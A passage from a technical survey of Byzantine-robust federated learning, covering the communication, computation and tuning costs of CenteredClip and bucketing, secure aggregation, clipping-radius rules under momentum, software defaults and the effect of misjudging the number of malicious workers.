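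ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, and the MNIST networks in these studies are also small. Language models are rare in this literature. One exception is *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, which reports training ALBERT-large, a model from 2019, with CenteredClip as part of a protocol that also checks workers and bans cheaters. The bans make it hard to tell how much of the protection came from clipping. Results on small image models may not carry over to much larger models, where gradient noise can have a different distribution and a fixed clipping radius may work less well at some stages of training than at others.

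Few of the experiments track the honest spread ρ² during training, although both repairs are supposed to keep the error proportional to it. Karimireddy and colleagues plotted how much momentum lengthens the honest vectors, not how far apart those vectors are. They also estimated B², which limits how much honest workers disagree relative to the length of the average gradient. It fell as the networks grew wider, as their argument about overparameterised models assumes.

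The error ratio that Allouah and colleagues plotted comes closest to the theoretical guarantee, but dividing by the spread hides how the spread changes. They measured the ratio only for rules that scale with their inputs, not for CenteredClip.

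## What the repairs cost in communication, computation and tuning

If the server receives every worker's vector, neither CenteredClip nor bucketing adds traffic. Each worker still uploads one vector per round and downloads the new model, and the server does the clipping or averaging itself. Communication increases if the server is not allowed to see individual vectors, or if there is no server.

### When the server sees only sums

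A gradient can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server see the sum of the workers' vectors but no individual vector. In a common version, each pair of workers agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its vector and the other subtracts. If two workers hold 3 and 5 and their mask is 40, they send 43 and −35, and the sum is still 8.

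A single secure sum is enough for one update of CenteredClip, as Karimireddy and colleagues note in the 2021 paper. Workers can infer the default centre, so each can clip its own difference from it, and the server needs only the total of the clipped differences. Medians, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing need more than a single secure sum because they compare individual vectors.

Each further update requires the server to broadcast the new centre and collect another secure sum. ResNet-20 has 270,000 parameters, so a vector with four bytes per entry takes up 1.1 megabytes. With five updates per round, each worker uploads 5.4 megabytes instead of 1.1 and downloads four extra centres. The exchanges must also run one after another, and each waits for the slowest worker. The server can't set the clipping radius from sorted distances, because it doesn't have access to the individual distances.

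A Byzantine worker can skip the clipping, and one unclipped vector is enough to control the sum. In *Progressive-Resolution Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Azimi-Abarghouyi (2026) uses the formula of a single CenteredClip update, with clients clipping around a shared reference, but only to keep the numbers within the range that the encoding can handle. His threat model excludes malformed inputs. He adds that checking inputs would take more work with each separately sealed sum. Repeated CenteredClip updates would also add work, since workers would have to prove each time that they had clipped.

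### Proving that a vector is short

The proof only has to show that the submitted vector has length at most τ, not which vector the worker started from, because a Byzantine worker could have started from any vector.

*Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol, can incorporate an existing technique for such proofs. The entries of the vector x must be whole numbers. If x is no longer than B, then B² − ‖x‖² is a non-negative whole number, and every such number is a sum of four squares. The worker therefore finds whole numbers a₁, …, a₄ with

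‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄² = B²

and proves that the equation holds without revealing x. For x = (3, 4, 5) and B = 10, the squared length is 50, and the remaining 50 equals 5² + 5² + 0² + 0². A vector with a squared length of 121 would need four squares that add up to −21, which is impossible.

However, the cryptography works with remainders after division by a large number q, where −21 is the same as q − 21, which is a sum of four squares. The worker must therefore also prove that none of the numbers is too large. If x has ℓ entries, it is enough that each of the ℓ + 4 numbers has absolute value below √(q/(2ℓ + 8)). Their squares then add up to less than q/2, so the sum can't wrap around.

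*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) reduces the work needed for the proof by changing the clipping. It limits the largest entry of the difference to τ rather than limiting the length, so the permitted region is a box instead of a ball. Workers submit each entry as separate bits (32 per entry in the experiments) and prove only that every bit is 0 or 1.

A box with half-width τ contains vectors as long as τ√d, where d is the number of entries. For ResNet-20, √d is about 520, so an attacker's vector can be about 520 times as long as under ordinary clipping. Shrinking the half-width to τ/√d restores the limit of τ on length, but also clips honest vectors that have a few large entries.

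*PRECAD* (2021) uses several servers instead. Each client splits its update into random shares, one per server, and a single share reveals nothing about the update. Together the servers can detect, with near certainty, a client that did not clip its update. The updates stay private only as long as the servers don't pool their shares.

### One secure sum per bucket

Bucketing doesn't require workers to prove the length of their vectors. The server computes one secure sum for each bucket, divides it by the bucket size s, and passes the resulting averages to a median. A Byzantine worker can still corrupt its own bucket's average, but the median is designed to tolerate some corrupted averages.

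*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) calls this arrangement SHARE. Workers are randomly grouped and share masks within their group. Smaller groups also need fewer masks, since 100 workers form 4,950 pairs in a single group but only 200 in 20 groups of five. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) also combines random buckets with a robust estimator and protection against a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it receives.

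Privacy now depends on the bucket size. In a bucket of two, a Byzantine worker who tells the server its own vector also reveals its partner's. Larger buckets make this harder, but attackers then contaminate a larger share of the buckets.

SHARE can repeat the grouping and aggregation several times per round to reduce the variance, but each repetition requires another upload. Repetition can also weaken privacy if workers submit the same vectors again. Suppose three workers hold a, b and c, and the server learns a + b, a + c and b + c from different groupings. It can recover a by adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result.

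### Without a server

BTARD, the protocol in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, divides the server's work among the machines. Each of n machines cuts its vector into n parts (slightly fewer in practice, because some machines check the others in each round). Machine j collects part j from all the others, runs CenteredClip on these parts and sends the result to everyone. CenteredClip's repeated updates need no further messages, because machine j already holds every machine's part j.

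Each machine sends n − 1 parts and then n − 1 copies of its result, each with d/n entries. This totals fewer than 2d numbers, however many machines take part. But a Byzantine machine can report a false result for its part, so BTARD needs checks that would be unnecessary with a trusted server, and these checks require more messages.

The radius has to suit a part rather than the whole vector. If a difference of length τ is spread evenly over 16 parts, each part has length τ/√16 = τ/4. One analysis of BTARD uses the same square-root scaling for the thresholds at which it clips gradient parts. It also assumes that every machine knows how many attackers are breaking the protocol in the current round, because the CenteredClip radius depends on their share.

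Clipped gossip is He and colleagues' method for networks without a server. Each machine sends its whole vector to its neighbours and clips the differences between their vectors and its own. The share of attackers it can tolerate depends on the network, as Karimireddy and colleagues note, and the limit is the spectral gap, which measures how quickly information spreads. The table gives counts for 100 machines and one exchange, without BTARD's checks.

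| Arrangement | Messages in total | Numbers sent by each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Central server | 200 | d (the server sends 100d) |
| BTARD | 19,800 | 1.98d |
| Clipped gossip on a ring | 200 | 2d |
| Clipped gossip, all machines connected | 9,900 | 99d |

BTARD and gossip on a ring move almost the same amount of data. BTARD sends many small messages and requires every machine to be able to reach every other, but it combines all the vectors in one round. With gossip, information from one machine takes 50 rounds to reach the opposite side of the ring.

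### Computation and memory

One update of CenteredClip computes n differences and their lengths, so it takes on the order of nd operations. Allouah and colleagues list the same order for the coordinate-wise median, dn log n for the trimmed mean, and dn² for both Krum and their own nearest-neighbour mixing, which compare all pairs of vectors. They argue that mixing is computationally feasible whenever Krum is, and that approximate search methods would make mixing faster.

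Bucketing takes about one vector addition per worker, but it reduces the aggregator's work by giving it fewer vectors. With 100 workers, Krum compares 4,950 pairs. With buckets of two, it receives 50 vectors and compares 1,225 pairs. The geometric median has no closed-form solution, so the server approximates it by passing over the vectors repeatedly, eight times in the bucketing paper's experiments. With 25 workers, the eight passes process 200 vectors in total, or 104 after bucketing in pairs.

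For a model as small as ResNet-20, these differences hardly matter. Computing all 4,950 distances involves about 1.3 billion coordinates, which is little work for a modern GPU. With a billion parameters, each round would involve about 5 trillion coordinates. Memory would also be a problem, because 100 vectors at four bytes per entry take up 400 gigabytes.

The server can run a single CenteredClip update without storing all the workers' vectors. It can clip each vector as it arrives, add it to a running total and discard it, so it stores only the centre and the total, which take 8 gigabytes. A second update requires all the vectors again. With bucketing, the server can randomly assign workers to buckets in advance and add each arriving vector to its bucket's total. Storing these totals takes 200 gigabytes when each bucket holds two vectors.

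### The clipping radius and momentum

The bucketing paper's rule τ = 10/(1 − β) only makes sense if workers send sums of past gradients rather than running averages. PyTorch, which Karimireddy and colleagues used, computes such sums with the update m ← βm + g, where g is the newest gradient. If the gradient stays the same, the sum grows to 1/(1 − β) times the gradient's length, which is ten times for β = 0.9.

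Noise grows more slowly than this because independent errors partly cancel, and its standard deviation rises by a factor of 1/√(1 − β²). The table compares this growth with three radius rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tested. All its figures are for summed gradients.

| β | Growth of noise | Growth of differences due to local data | Fixed τ | 10/√(1 − β) | 10/(1 − β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
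| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The square-root rule therefore suits workers with similar data, whose vectors differ mainly because of noise, while the linear rule suits workers with different data. For software that averages, every radius in the table must be multiplied by 1 − β, which makes the linear rule a constant τ = 10. Copying 10/(1 − β) into such software with β = 0.9 makes the radius ten times too large, and attackers can then shift the estimate ten times as far.

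In their 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues kept τ fixed for summed gradients, so the two papers' rules for τ differ by a factor of ten at β = 0.9 and a hundred at β = 0.99. The rules may differ partly because the 2021 experiments with momentum gave every worker similar data, while the later experiments sorted the data by label.

The later test used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and β values of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Training with momentum and the fixed radius converged, but more slowly. The linear rule usually did better than the square-root rule, and bucketing made it more stable. But when the Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels, the scaled radius failed at β = 0.99. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute this to very large gradients and to heterogeneity becoming dominant, and they recommend the linear rule with β = 0.9.

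The radius may not be the only cause of that failure. Summing gradients also makes the model's steps up to 1/(1 − β) times as long as averaging them would. If the experiment kept the paper's default learning rate of 0.01, β = 0.99 had the same effect as averaging with a learning rate of 1. A fixed radius of 10 would have helped by limiting how quickly the server's output could grow. The test shows that the combination can fail, but not whether a smaller learning rate would have prevented the failure.

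The 2021 grid of clipping radii was run without momentum, so it could not have revealed this problem, and it does not show that a radius chosen without momentum still works with it. The grid also tested one, three and five updates per round, and the results support using one update against the attacks it included. At the largest radius, 1,000, the server probably clipped nothing, in which case the first update returns the plain average and later ones change nothing.

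### Defaults in software

The federated learning library fedlib sets τ = 5 and runs five updates per round in its code, although its documentation gives a default τ of 10. It starts the centre at zero and carries it over between rounds. *Implement CenteredClip in averager*, a proposed change on GitHub to the Hivemind training library, uses τ = 1 and 20 updates. Experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) combined buckets of two with τ = 100 and a single update.

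The table shows how far the centre can move in one round at each setting. The last column is the largest error attackers can cause when they are a tenth of the workers, all honest workers send the same vector, and the centre starts at that vector.

| Setting | τ | Updates | Largest movement | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fedlib | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.56 |
| Hivemind proposal | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
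| *FedSECA* experiments | 100 | 1 | 100 | 20 |

The last error is 20 rather than 10 because a tenth of the workers can contaminate a fifth of the pairs. Whether any of these values is suitable depends on the lengths of honest vectors. Those lengths vary with the model, the learning task and the form of momentum, so a user who keeps a default is guessing at them.

The fedlib code also fails when a worker sends an infinite value, whatever the choice of τ. The code computes an infinite length and scales the vector by zero, and infinity times zero gives "not a number". This value enters the new centre and carries over to every later round. The server has to reject such vectors before clipping.

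### Misjudging the number of attackers

Choosing a safe s for bucketing requires an estimate of how many workers are Byzantine, which the medians don't need on their own.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when a server prepares for f̂ Byzantine workers and the true number is f. If f̂ is less than f, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a trimmed mean drops the three largest and three smallest of 16 values, but four attackers send an arbitrarily large M while everyone else sends 0. One M remains among the ten values left, so the output is M/10.

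If f̂ is too high, the error stays bounded but grows. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are f attackers, a rule built for f̂ attackers has a coefficient κ of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂), and that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this lower bound. With 16 workers and four attackers, the lower bound is 0.5 for f̂ = 4 and 1.4 for f̂ = 7.

They also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

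| Assumed attackers f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by just one ruined training. Overestimating it lowered the score by only two or three points when workers had similar data, but by up to 22 points when their data differed a lot. The attackers sent only random noise, so a cleverer attack might change these figures.

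The experiment did not include bucketing, but the same trade-off applies to the bucket size s. Suppose a server with 100 workers sets s so that attackers can contaminate at most a quarter of the buckets. If it is configured for two attackers, it uses s = 12. If there are ten, they contaminate about three quarters of the full buckets on average, and the median fails. A server configured for ten attackers uses s = 2, and if there are only two, it gives up most of the averaging it could safely have used.

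### Choosing a bucket size for 20 workers

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues found that buckets of two (s = 2) were usually enough. They tested 53 workers under inner product manipulation, with CenteredClip as the base rule. Larger buckets made training converge faster, but buckets of two still worked when the share of attackers approached 25 per cent. Thirteen attackers, just under a quarter of the workers, can contaminate only a minority of these buckets, at most 13 of 27.

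Suppose a server has 20 workers, two of them suspected of being Byzantine, and uses the geometric median. The table gives the sharper bound for bucketing with this rule, in units of ρ². The last column gives the smallest number of attackers who could contaminate at least half of the buckets.

| Bucket size s | Buckets | Most contaminated by two attackers | Bound on the squared error | Attackers needed for half |
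|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | none | 2 |

Buckets of two have the lowest bound and leave room for two more attackers than expected. The theorem's formula, with a limit just below one half, would give s = 4, which has a worse bound than no bucketing. If there were then a third attacker, the three would contaminate three of the five buckets whenever they landed in different ones. This has probability (16/19) · (12/18), so it would happen in about 56 per cent of rounds.

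If only one worker is Byzantine, buckets of four give a better bound than pairs, 0.9 compared with 1.3. But the server would have to be confident that there is only one. With pairs (s = 2), three attackers raise the bound to about 3.1, slightly more than the 2.9 without bucketing, but they can't gain a majority of the buckets.
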